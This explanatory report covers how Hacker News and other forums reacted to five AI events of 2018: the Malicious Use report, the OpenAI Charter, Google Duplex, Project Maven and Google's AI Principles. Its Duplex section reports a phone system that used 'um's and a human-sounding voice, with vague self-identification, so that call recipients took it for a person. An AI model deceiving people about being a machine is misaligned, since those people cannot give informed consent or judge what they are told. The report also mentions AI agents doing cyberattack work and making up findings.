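# Hacker News in 2018 on the OpenAI Charter, Project Maven and Google Duplex

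## The five events of 2018 and how Hacker News received them

Hacker News is a forum for programmers and startup founders. Y Combinator, an investment firm that backs companies in their first months, owns and funds the site. Users submit links, vote for the ones that interest them and comment on them. A link and its comments form a thread, and the link's votes add up to a public score in points.

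Between February and June 2018, Hacker News users discussed five AI events. Two involved OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, and three involved Google.

- February: Twenty-six authors published the Malicious Use report, on how people could deliberately misuse AI and what to do about it. OpenAI's own post about the report reached Hacker News on 22 February, by the dating of Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a third-party tally of the laboratory's posts on the forum.
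- March to June: The news site Gizmodo revealed in March that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Staff protested, Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, covered the first resignations on 14 May, and on 1 June The Intercept (2018) was among the outlets reporting that Google would not renew the contract.
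- 9 April: OpenAI published its Charter, the principles by which it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- 8 May: Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned businesses and booked appointments in a human-sounding voice. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, described how it worked on the company's research blog the same day.
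- 7 June: Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, posted the company's AI Principles, seven objectives and four kinds of AI application it would not pursue. As the blog summary *Google's principles on AI* (2019) notes, this was a month after Duplex; it was also six days after the Maven withdrawal.

### How a link rises and sinks

A thread's position on the front page affects how many people see it and can vote for it. According to the January 2026 version of Hacker News's FAQ, the basic ranking rule divides a story's points by a power of the time since its submission. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), an outside analysis, gives the same kind of formula and calls the exponent by its usual name, gravity. These descriptions date from before and after 2018, so the rule very probably applied then too.

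A story with P points and an age of t hours has the value P / t^g, where g is the gravity. If g is 2, for simplicity, a story with 50 points after two hours has a value of 50/4, or 12.5. To keep that value, it needs 200 points at four hours and 800 at eight. Hardly any stories grow that fast for long, so even very popular threads slide off the front page.

Luck also matters a good deal. In 2013, according to *How Hacker News ranking really works*, the software recalculated a story's position only when somebody voted for it, except that every 30 seconds it also recalculated one story picked at random from the top 50. A link could therefore sit too high for many minutes because nobody was voting for it. Good links also sank unnoticed often enough that the site built a procedure to rescue them. According to the moderator who posts as dang, software makes a first pass through the stories, then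 moderators and a small number of users review what remains and choose which ones go back up for a second chance.

Users cannot downvote a story, but they can flag it. Flags lower its rank and, in sufficient number, kill it, though other users can then vouch for it and bring it back. According to the FAQ, a story's rank also depends on anti-abuse software, weights attached to particular accounts or sites, direct action by moderators, and software that demotes "overheated discussions". Comments can be downvoted, and those with too many downvotes fade to grey. Threads close after two weeks. If that limit already applied in 2018, the threads preserve only first reactions, since nobody in the April thread on the Charter could return in June to compare it with Google's principles, and the Duplex thread had closed before Google gave up Maven.

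Flagging matters for these five stories because several of them were political. Hacker News's guidelines, as they stood in May 2026, define the site's subject matter as "anything that gratifies one's intellectual curiosity". Under them, most stories about politics are off-topic unless they are evidence of some interesting new phenomenon, and anything that would make the television news is probably off-topic too. One user could reasonably see a new phenomenon in a staff revolt over a drone contract (engineers with a veto over their employer's customers), while another saw ordinary politics and flagged the story.

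By then, people had long argued about whether the ranking punished such stories. In *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)* (2014), a thread about a blog post that accused the ranking algorithm of penalising social issues, a member of the site's staff denied the accusation. The staff member said the pattern came mostly from user flags and from software that detects people who organise to vote together, but added that staff sometimes marked down a whole topic for a while to stop copycat and follow-up stories from clogging the front page. They had done this to stories about the US National Security Agency. Maven was the kind of news that produces follow-ups, with a disclosure, a letter, resignations, leaked emails and a withdrawal in about three months. No evidence shows that moderators marked it down, but a story that arrives in five instalments spreads its votes over more threads than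 a one-day announcement like Duplex.

Under the site's guidelines, commenters should also answer the strongest plausible interpretation of what someone wrote, avoid shallow dismissals of other people's work, and keep ideological battles off the site. Some of the current rules, such as the ban on AI-generated comments, were added after 2018, but the rule against shallow dismissals is older.

The best evidence from the period about who these people were is anecdotal. Y Combinator (2018) published a list of its favourite comments from April and May. One commenter had built a virtual pizza builder for Domino's in 2002, and another was making an emulator of the 8088, a late-1970s processor, accurate to the single clock cycle. A third recalled bringing the language Objective-C to the Amiga home computer around 1986. When a user described exchanging emails with John Carmack, the programmer known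 for the game *Doom*, Carmack joined the thread. Y Combinator chose these comments for charm, so they are not a representative sample, but they fit a readership of working programmers, many with decades of experience, as does the monthly thread of job advertisements.

### The forum's ties to OpenAI

Two of the five threads were about OpenAI, which Sam Altman had co-chaired since its founding. In the spring of 2018 he was also president of Y Combinator, the firm that owned Hacker News.

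In *New Hacker News Guideline*, Altman (2015) announced the rule against "gratuitous negativity" and credited the idea to the site's own team. He comments on the forum under the name sama, and in a remark from about 2020 he told readers to treat near-term AGI as a real possibility and pointed them to the Charter. Michael Seibel, who ran Y Combinator's startup programme, also linked Y Combinator to OpenAI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* (2018) lists him among the new donors that OpenAI announced on 20 February 2018, within days of the Malicious Use report. In the same announcement, Elon Musk left the board. Altman later moved to OpenAI permanently, and the laboratory named him chief executive when it set up its for-profit arm in 2019.

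It is unclear whether any of this helped OpenAI on the forum. According to the FAQ, the site's team is editorially independent and moderates less when Y Combinator or one of its startups is the subject. The firm does get some privileges, including job advertisements on the front page and guaranteed places there for startup launches. These are the site's own claims, and the promise about moderation may not have covered OpenAI, which was not a Y Combinator startup in the ordinary sense.

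The scores are better evidence. Plushcap counts 42 OpenAI posts on Hacker News in 2018, and 13 of them finished with six points or fewer. If Hacker News had systematically promoted OpenAI's posts, nearly a third of them would probably not have scored so low. The count would not show a favour to one particular post, or goodwill from users who admired Altman and upvoted without any involvement from moderators.

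### What the scores show

The figures below for the Google threads are snapshots from about the first day of each thread. The figures for OpenAI's posts are later totals from Plushcap, which does not give comment counts.

| Thread | Points | Comments | When counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Duplex | 1,241 | 514 | 9 May 2018 |
| OpenAI Five | 646 | no figure | later total |
| AI and Compute | 347 | no figure | later total |
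| Malicious Use report (OpenAI's post) | 330 | no figure | later total |
| OpenAI Charter | 238 | no figure | later total |
| Leaked Google emails on Maven | 152 | 130 | 1 June 2018 |
| Iterated Amplification | 41 | no figure | later total |
| AI Safety via Debate | 4 | no figure | later total |

Counts for the threads on the Google resignations and the AI Principles are missing, so it is unclear how Maven as a whole compared with Duplex.

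A thread's final score can be much higher than its score in a snapshot. A page introducing OpenAI's research had 21 points in a mid-May snapshot and ended with 124. The thread on the leaked emails therefore received at least 152 points, and the true gap between it and the Charter thread may be small or even reversed. The Duplex figure is more impressive for the same reason, since that thread had passed everything OpenAI posted that year within about a day.

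Duplex also got more points than other Google announcements from the same developer conference. In the same snapshot, the news that Chromebooks could run Linux programs had 436 points and the new version of Android had 236. *Issue #402* (2018) of Hacker Newsletter, an independent weekly digest of the forum, listed Duplex second that Friday, behind a piece on teaching functional programming to a six-year-old.

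OpenAI's two policy documents did well compared with the laboratory's other posts. Out of 42 posts, the Malicious Use report ranked fourth and the Charter seventh, and the median post got about 129 points. The report got almost three times as many points as the post that announced OpenAI's new supporters and Musk's departure (113). Both documents ranked below OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that played the video game *Dota 2*, and AI and Compute, an analysis of how fast the computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing. A practical guide to running a cluster of 2,500 machines, with 265 points, ranked between the report and the Charter.

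Users showed less interest in technical research on AI safety. Iterated Amplification and AI Safety via Debate, both proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly, got 41 and 4 points respectively. These scores are weak evidence that users preferred discussing the dangers of AI to reading about work on reducing them, because scores depend partly on luck. Users submitted AI and Compute twice on the same day, and one copy ended on 347 points and the other on 3, so a score of 4 can mean that few people saw the post. But a magazine article about the idea behind Debate was also submitted on 4 May and again on 15 May, and early snapshots show 5 points for one copy and 9 for the other, with no comments on either. Several low scores are harder to attribute to luck than one, so some real lack of interest seems likely, though it is unclear how much.

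Points are a poor guide to importance. On 11 June 2018 OpenAI posted "Improving Language Understanding with Unsupervised Learning", which introduced the first of the GPT models that later led to ChatGPT. It got 191 points, six fewer than a post about a contest for programs that play old Sega games.

An upvote doesn't necessarily mean agreement either. The guidelines ask people to vote for what they personally find interesting, so a reader who thought the Charter was empty talk could properly upvote it to see others criticize it. Stories can't be downvoted, so the Charter's 238 points count only upvotes and don't show how many readers disliked the document or read the title and moved on.

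The thread on the leaked Maven emails had 130 comments and 152 points, or about 0.86 comments per point, compared with 0.41 for Duplex. A technical piece on attacking web browsers, in the same snapshot as the emails, had 0.22. People who came to the Maven thread were unusually ready to comment. A high ratio usually means disagreement, but not always, since the Android announcement reached 0.77 and few people worry about Android. If the software that demotes overheated threads reacts to this sort of ratio, it would also have held down the Maven thread's score, but the site does not publish its criteria.

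Slashdot, an older technology site where editors choose the stories, is another forum of programmers to compare with Hacker News. Its readers left 103 comments under *Google Assistant Will Call Businesses For You Via 'Duplex'* and 469 under *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. They left 283 under *Google Workers Urge CEO To Pull Out of Pentagon AI Project*, when the staff letter had more than 3,100 signatures, and 59 under *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. The resignations story drew more than four times as many comments as the Duplex story on Slashdot, whereas on Hacker News the Duplex thread had about four times as many as the one Maven thread with a count. The missing threads might narrow that gap a good deal. Even so, the Duplex demonstration drew 514 comments in a day on Hacker News and 103 on Slashdot, a large enough difference to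 be a reason not to read either forum's enthusiasm as the mood of software engineers in general.

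## Misuse and deception in the Malicious Use report and Duplex threads

In February 2018 the Malicious Use report listed synthetic speech among the tools that attackers could soon use to impersonate people. In May Google played developers two Duplex phone calls in which a computer passed for a human. The arguments about the two overlap because both concern what happens when software can cheaply do what used to need a person. The comments in both Hacker News threads were unavailable for this report, so the positions below come from other forums, blogs and interviews of the time.

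### What the Malicious Use report argued

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers only deliberate harm from technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. It excludes accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers.

The Malicious Use report predicted that AI would expand existing threats, and its main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a particular victim and then writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. Spear phishing works better than bulk spam but takes skilled labour. As a hypothetical example, if the research for one message costs $20 and one message in twenty succeeds, each victim costs the attacker $400, so only fairly rich targets are worth attacking. If software does the research for ten cents, each victim costs $2, and nearly everyone is worth attacking.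 More criminals could also attempt it, including some who don't speak the victim's language.

AI would also make new attacks possible. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team of humans could steer every drone in a large swarm. AI systems have their own weaknesses, too. A few altered pixels can make a car's software misread a stop sign that any driver would recognise. Finally, the Malicious Use report predicted that the typical attack would become more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace.

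The report sorted these threats into digital security (hacking and phishing), physical security (drones and robots) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and faked video). One of its physical scenarios takes place at a ministry in Berlin. A cleaning robot of the same make as the ministry's own follows two of the ministry's robots from the underground car park into a service lift. It sweeps corridors and collects litter with the others until it recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where somebody paid cash for it, and they have no further leads. The scenario needs little AI because the bomb is old technology and the robot is an ordinary product. The software only has to find its way around, behave normally and recognise a face for the killer to carry out the attack without being there.

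The Malicious Use report makes four general recommendations, including that researchers take seriously that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve helpful or harmful ends, and that they borrow methods from fields with more experience of the problem, such as computer security. In *Preparing for malicious uses of AI*, the post that Hacker News users discussed, OpenAI likewise urged the field to get better at evaluating research projects for possible abuse. The most contentious suggestion was to reconsider how openly researchers publish some results.

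### Whether the warning was timely or overblown

The report had treated fake video as a general problem of scale and falling skill requirements. While it was still being written, people on Reddit began using face-swapping software to make fake pornographic videos, which helped the case that its warning was timely. Miles Brundage, the report's first author, described in Y Combinator's podcast episode *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018) how he and his coauthors added a passage about these "deepfakes". The Centre for the Governance of AI lists the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters among hundreds of outlets that covered the report.

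Some readers were more skeptical. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (2018), a thread on the Wilders Security forum, one commenter conceded that the threats "may be overhyped" but still wanted safeguards because machine learning was spreading into every field. A harsher critic could cite the report itself, in which Brundage and colleagues knew of "no publicly documented evidence of AI-based attacks". They did cite a survey in which 62% of respondents at Black Hat, a security conference, expected such attacks within a year, but the survey came from Cylance, which sold AI-based antivirus software.

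The Malicious Use report had already answered that the evidence would be hard to find, because a successful phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a program wrote it. This is a fair point, but it also meant that nobody in 2018 could easily have proved the report wrong.

Others thought the report was thin on remedies. *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), a blog post from 21 February, counted 38 pages on what could go wrong. Much of the eight-page chapter on interventions consists of questions for further research, and an appendix has more. Brundage and colleagues said they wanted to draw attention to possible measures rather than propose specific ones that might not be viable. An engineer who wanted to know what to do differently would still have found little beyond testing systems by attacking them and thinking harder about misuse.

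The main question was whether AI would make attacks enough cheaper or better for attackers to bother using it, given how well ordinary phishing and malware already worked. By 2025 some attackers were using it. In August of that year Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it described an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though the AI also made up some of its findings and only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

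Anthropic has mixed motives for publishing reports like these, which are embarrassing but also advertise what its models can do. Still, the reports describe the change that Brundage and colleagues predicted, in which software replaces the skilled labour that used to limit attacks. Their prediction was right about the direction and probably somewhat early about hacking.

Brundage guessed on the podcast that physical attacks would be harder than digital ones, because robots cost money, hardware breaks, and perception is much more difficult in the real world than on a fixed set of test images. The order of events also fits this guess, since fake videos and automated hacking have spread faster among criminals than attacks with exploding cleaning robots.

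### Whether researchers should publish less

In 2018 machine-learning researchers routinely posted their papers online, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether some results, particularly in digital security, should go through a risk assessment before publication. They also raised the possibility of sharing dangerous work only among trusted organisations, or of "central access", where customers use a system through a provider's service without getting a copy of it.

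On the podcast, Brundage gave the example of a researcher who finds an image that fools a neural network used by millions of driverless cars. Posting the image at once could cause tens of thousands of crashes, so the researcher should warn the manufacturers first. Computer security already has a similar norm, called responsible disclosure, under which the finding is still made public eventually.

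His fellow guest Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT and had worked on public policy at Google, thought that open publication should be the default. He argued that if researchers hold back, nobody outside their laboratories knows what is possible, and governments make policy "in the dark". Defenders against misuse also need to know what attackers can do. Brundage also accepted openness as the norm but wanted a delay in a few areas. He said that people might reasonably reconsider that norm if great-power competition grew or if somebody used AI in a catastrophic cyberattack.

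A more political objection is that restricting publication would concentrate power in the companies that do it. The Malicious Use report warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is commercial. It also predicted that relying on large technology firms for protection would increase their hold on data and power. The report partly conceded another objection, that restriction would fail. It said that limiting the spread of code was unlikely to succeed fully, because compliance would be imperfect and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. The main hope was to slow down less capable attackers.

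The dispute is over whether a delay hinders attackers more than everybody else. The answer depends on the kind of result. A delay is useful for a flaw in a specific product because the product's owner can fix it, but a general capability has no owner, and other people may already be building it. *How Should We Manage AI threats?* (2019), a letter in a newsletter from the education company deeplearning.ai, complained about a paper on generating fake comments for news articles, and its author recalled an acquaintance who had been building a similar tool a few years earlier.

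OpenAI tried the cautious approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it released in stages over nine months, citing the risk of misuse. It had said in its 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less. Outside researchers built a comparable model before the last stage, and when OpenAI released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Both sides could find support in this outcome, since the delay did little visible harm but it is unclear whether it prevented any.

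Central access turned out to matter more. OpenAI sold its next model, GPT-3, as an online service, and other leading developers later did the same with their best systems. This concentrated power, as the critics feared, but it also let Anthropic detect the 2025 espionage campaign and ban the accounts involved, because the attackers were using its service. Developers can't monitor use in this way when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

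### How Duplex made a phone call

At Google's demonstration in May, Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex booking a haircut and trying to reserve a restaurant table. In the first call, according to Scientific American, the voice said it was calling on behalf of a client and said "um" before naming the date. The people who answered showed no sign of knowing they were talking to a machine.

Leviathan and Matias explained that Duplex used speech recognition to turn the other person's words into text. A neural network trained on anonymised phone conversations then produced a reply, which a synthetic voice read out. The network's inputs were the text, features of the audio, the conversation so far and details such as the service wanted. Context was essential because "OK for 4" can mean four people or four o'clock.

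Duplex adjusted its response time to what the other person said. People expect an instant answer to "hello?", so in such cases it used faster, less accurate methods, sometimes skipping the main network, to respond in under a tenth of a second. After a complicated sentence, it paused slightly longer because that sounded more natural. Its "um"s covered joins between mismatched pieces of recorded sound and filled the time while it was still processing, much as people say "um" while thinking. Google's user studies found that conversations with "um"s sounded more familiar and natural.

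Duplex's engineering drew a lot of deserved admiration, but the system could only book restaurants and hair appointments and ask about holiday opening hours. It could not hold a general conversation. When it detected a task it couldn't complete, it signalled to a human operator, who could finish the job. A commenter in Slashdot's *Google Executive Addresses Horrifying Reaction To Uncanny AI Tech* guessed that it would "fail in very weird ways" in more complex conversations. Google's decision to restrict it to a few tasks suggests that its engineers would have agreed.

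### Whether the calls were real

Some people thought the demonstration was too good to be true. One commenter on a forum for machine-learning students and practitioners, in the thread *Google's new assistant and Duplex*, called it "like Watson on Steroids, or a complete fake". Watson was the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

The news site Axios had more specific reasons for doubt, which PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?* reports. In the demo recordings, neither business gave its name or asked for a phone number, and there was no background noise. When Axios called real salons and restaurants, the staff always gave the name first, and most of the calls had noise from hair dryers or plates. Google would not name the businesses, even in confidence, and did not promptly say whether it had edited the calls. *Basic Questions About Google Duplex* (2018),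 a blog post that collected the doubts, quotes the developer Joe Cieplinski, who suspected that the call was real but that Google had prepared the person who answered to follow a script.

Sceptics tried to identify the restaurant in a photograph from Google's announcement, which showed two of its engineers eating a meal that Duplex had booked. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, asked his Twitter followers where it was, and according to BGR (2018) somebody suggested a location within 22 minutes. PhoneArena later added to its headline that the restaurant had been found and that the calls were edited.

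In late June Google let reporters take Duplex calls themselves. *Google's Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2018) describes how the company hired a Thai restaurant in New York and a hummus restaurant in California for the day and had journalists play the staff. OSnews' *Talking to Duplex* treated the result as a defeat for what it called the "truther movement", and it was right on the main question, because the technology existed and worked live. But each reporter at the California event had only about a minute and a half, according to the KQED journalist who was there, and everybody knew the caller was a machine. The test could not show how often Duplex would succeed with a busy waiter on an ordinary evening.

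Better evidence on that came in May 2019, when the New York Times reported Google's own figures. About 25% of Duplex calls began with a human caller, and a human stepped in during about 15% of the rest, so the system handled about 64% of calls alone. The Takeout summarized the finding in its headline, *Google's Human-Sounding, Reservation-Making Robots Are Sometimes Just Humans*. The 64% figure fits Leviathan and Matias's statement that the system completed most of its tasks without help, but it is much lower than many people would have assumed after hearing the two recordings.

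### Whether the machine should identify itself

The sharper dispute was about the people on the other end of the calls. Zeynep Tufekci, a scholar of technology and society at the University of North Carolina, called the performance "deliberate deception". Google could truthfully say that the "um"s made the conversation more comfortable, but they did so partly by making the listener believe the caller was human. The opening post of *Hi there This is um Skynet*, a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, also reported an objection to using unwitting people as test subjects and recording them. That objection would apply even if the voice were unconvincing.

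Others saw no problem. A commenter in Slashdot's *Should Calls From Google's 'Duplex' System Include Initial Warning Announcements?* (2018) wrote that "there is no logical reason" to warn anyone, provided the system worked as well as it had in the demonstrations, with staff ready to take over when it failed. The strongest version of this view is that the receptionist loses nothing, because the booking is genuine, a customer will turn up, and the call takes no longer than usual.

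The two sides disagree about whether people have an interest in knowing if they are talking to a machine, regardless of how the call turns out. Experiments cannot entirely settle that. But the argument against disclosure depends on the machine being competent and honest, and the receptionist cannot check either during the call. Allowing machines not to disclose what they are would also protect callers with worse intentions than Google's.

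Duplex could only book tables and haircuts, but it raised worries about robocalls because it showed that a computer could hold a convincing phone conversation. The economics of spear phishing also apply to phone fraud. One participant in the machine-learning forum complained that research on detecting fake audio and images was falling behind research on making them. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Those calls were technically cruder than Duplex because they used a cloned voice but involved no conversation.

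Despite these worries, Duplex had a real benefit. Leviathan and Matias pointed out that it could make calls for people with hearing impairments and people who don't speak the local language. Many others hate using the phone. A commenter on Product Hunt, a site where users discuss new products, called booking appointments "one of my most loathed tasks". But none of these people needs the machine to pretend to be human, and disclosure would hurt them only if businesses hung up on callers that identified themselves as automated.

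Google gave way quickly. On the day of the announcement, Leviathan and Matias called transparency "a key part" of the service but did not commit to any wording. By 10 May the company was saying that Duplex would identify itself. Meyer (2018) considered this belated in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*. Later that month, executives told staff that the bot would introduce itself as the Google assistant, according to OSnews' *Google's Duplex will warn that calls are recorded*.

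In the June press test, Duplex described itself as an automated booking service. In an early real call that November, covered in Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls*, it said only that it was calling from Google and that the call might be recorded. A restaurant worker could easily have taken it for a human employee of Google. Since human operators placed some of the calls, Google may have wanted wording that was true of both human and automated callers, but this disclosure fell short of what it had promised in May.

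Legislators have since moved unevenly towards requiring disclosure. A California law passed in 2018, in force since July 2019, bans bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It covers only online communication, so it probably wouldn't reach a phone call like Duplex's. In February 2024, after the New Hampshire calls, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the existing law on robocalls, which generally requires the recipient's consent. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to what Duplex's critics wanted. Its transparency rules, with a start date of August 2026, require providers to design systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious from the context, which is less likely when the imitation is good.

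## Whether engineers should build AI for the military

The complaints about Project Maven came from Google's own employees, many of whom learned about the contract from an internal mailing list about a week before the press reported it. The comments in the 2018 Hacker News threads on Maven are also unavailable, so the positions below come from other forums, the press and a February 2019 Hacker News thread about a protest by several Microsoft employees against a contract with the US Army.

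### How Google got into Maven and out again

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones were collecting more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron revealed Google's part in March 2018 in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. The software was meant to recognize up to 38 categories of object, and it let the Pentagon track individuals as they came and went. The military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017.

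A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing access to TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. The technology flagged images for a human to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". But TensorFlow is free, so the Pentagon could have downloaded it without a contract. Google was also supplying engineering help, as ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* pointed out. (ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, is a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons.)

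By 4 April more than 3,100 Google employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). They wanted Sundar Pichai to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) reproduces their further argument that the work would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

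Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, promised staff a set of ethical principles before the company took on more work of this kind. But some employees still left a staff meeting worried about JEDI, a much larger military cloud contract. Fortune (2018) reported that a defence official had described Maven as a pathfinder for further Google projects at the Pentagon.

The academics' letter supported the staff and went further, asking Google to give up all military technology, keep users' personal data out of military operations and back an international ban on autonomous weapons. By 25 June it had 1,179 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google's co-founder Larry Page at Stanford.

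About a dozen employees resigned in May, when the staff letter had about 4,000 signatures. *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018), published by Common Dreams, quotes one who could no longer in good faith recommend joining Google and so saw no reason to stay. Another told Gizmodo, in a remark that Gray repeats, that they were "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns. In the article that Slashdot users were discussing, an employee complained that Google should have dealt with the ethics before it signed the contract. These complaints are largely about how Google made the decision, and someone who doesn't object to military work could share them.

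Leaked emails then undermined Google's claim that the contract was worth only $9 million. According to Slashdot's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Military Drone AI Work To Grow Exponentially*, the company's sales staff expected revenue to rise from $15 million to $250 million a year, and executives called Maven "directly related" to a cloud contract worth billions. The Intercept also reported that Google tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor, ECS Federal.

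Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that Greene told staff on 1 June that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, so work on Maven could continue for up to nine more months. According to the report that Slashdot quoted, she said Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. The Intercept (2019) described Google as hedging about its exit that March, when a spokesperson would only repeat an email from the executive Kent Walker about making the "transition" in line with Google's principles and contractual commitments.

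### The case for refusing and the case for helping

The staff letter contains the main argument for refusing: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." A commenter in a 2013 Hacker News thread on engineers' ethics had taken the opposite view, that unintended uses of an invention are beyond its maker's control. The commenter's example was Alan Turing, who is not to blame for everything people have since done with computers. That seems right about Turing, but it is a weak defense of Google, because Google knew who the customer was and what the customer wanted to find.

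A former weapons contractor for the US Department of Energy gave a more careful answer in the Slashdot thread on the leaked emails. The commenter had worked on explosives and a large aircraft gun, and accepted "non-zero responsibility" for anyone these weapons might kill, but said the pilot, the people giving the pilot orders, and taxpayers who don't do everything they can to stop it should accept responsibility too. The commenter did not think the work had been unethical. On this view, whether to take the job depends on whether the cause is good.

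In the 2019 Hacker News thread, several users who favoured helping the military argued that a democracy needs weapons, that China and Russia will build them regardless, and that private companies such as Boeing and Texas Instruments have always supplied both soldiers and civilians. Others answered that people who take a job at Lockheed know what it makes, whereas people who join a consumer software company haven't agreed to do military work. One pointed out that the American technology industry employs many immigrants, who might be asked to build weapons for use against people they know.

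Some people also defended the work on humanitarian grounds. TechSpot's *Founder of Project Maven 'alarmed' at Google's decision to walk away* reported that Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary who founded Maven, said its software might save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians. Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi (2018), in *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*, likewise thought that better analysis of drone footage could reduce civilian casualties by helping operators recognise the right people. Commenters on Slashdot and in the Boing Boing forum's *A dozen googlers quit over Google's military drone contract* made similar points about accurate weapons and bystanders.

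### Whether labelling images is part of killing

Google's phrase "non-offensive uses" depends on a distinction between finding an object and attacking it. In the 2018 pilot, the software marked something as a vehicle, an analyst looked at it, and another person decided what to do. Some Slashdot commenters on the resignations similarly distinguished sorting footage from building a weapon.

The academics argued against the distinction in two ways. Some American drone strikes, they wrote, target people because of patterns in long-range surveillance footage rather than anything they are known to have done. In those strikes, the labels serve as the evidence for choosing a target. Even perfectly accurate labels wouldn't help much, since software can correctly record that a man visited a house four times without establishing whether he is a militant. ICRAC also predicted that commanders who came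 to trust the software would be tempted to reduce or drop human review. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones. Kate Conger discussed the same fear on the radio programme On the Media.

One Slashdot commenter gave a practical reason to expect this. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and the obvious remedy is a drone that can finish its mission alone. Jamming has since become routine in the war in Ukraine, where both sides have fitted attack drones with software that follows a target after the link fails.

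The argument about sparing civilians is about the accuracy of each strike, but Maven's purpose was to get through more footage. In a hypothetical example, a force short of analysts carries out 100 strikes, and 10% of them kill a bystander. Better software cuts that rate to 5% but also finds targets quickly enough for 300 strikes, so the number of strikes that kill bystanders rises from 10 to 15. Whether the software saves lives depends on how the military uses the time saved, which Google had no control over.

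By 2026 Maven was drawing attention for its speed. A news report quoted in a Hacker News thread of March 2026 credited Maven and the AI model built into it with helping the US military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. NDTV's *Project Maven*, which carries an Agence France-Presse report from April, also describes the programme as central to the strikes. Other companies built this much-changed system, and the reports don't show that any of Google's code survives in it. But Google joined the programme on the understanding that its work was non-offensive, and within eight years the programme had become a targeting system.

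Google could hardly have prevented this by contract. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* noted that the software for processing drone footage would be the same for a permitted operation over Iraq as for a forbidden one over Afghanistan. Because Google had built on open-source code, the Pentagon could also keep refining an algorithm after receiving it. So the academics were right that labelling could not stay separate from targeting for long. The reports about Maven in Iran do not establish their further claim that armed drones were "just a short step" from killing without supervision.

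### Whether refusal changes anything

Many people thought the protest was pointless because somebody else would do the work. A commenter in the Straight Dope forum thread *Your company/division pivots and starts working on weapons of war* expected "some pretty bright engineers and scientists" to continue the work elsewhere.

They were right about Maven itself. More than 100 companies attended an industry event about the project in October 2017, according to Gray, and the leaked emails named Amazon as a competitor for the contract. After Google left, other firms added to the system. According to a trade-press article quoted in the March 2026 Hacker News thread, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, took the lead with a prototype award in 2021. Google's departure may have slowed the project for a while, but there is no good evidence either way.

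People often combined this argument with a warning that refusal would help China, but the two are hard to reconcile. If other American firms can easily replace Google, its withdrawal doesn't weaken the United States much. The replacements might be somewhat worse or slower, but then both arguments become weaker. Work's complaint about China was more specific. He said that anything Google developed at its AI centre there would end up with the Chinese military, and that he had not seen any employees object to that. Google could have answered this charge of inconsistency either by closing the Chinese centre or by returning to Maven.

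The protest affected Google more than the Pentagon. *Google Engineers Refused to Build Security Tool to Win Military Contracts* (Weinstein, 2018) relayed a Bloomberg report that, earlier in 2018, a group of influential engineers in the cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. In October, Google dropped its bid for the $10 billion JEDI contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI Principles (Detrick, 2018).

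This restraint had limits. The Intercept (2019) reported that employees worried Google was helping military and police customers indirectly, by providing money and technology to other companies. The Pentagon later scrapped JEDI, and Google won a share of the replacement contract in 2022.

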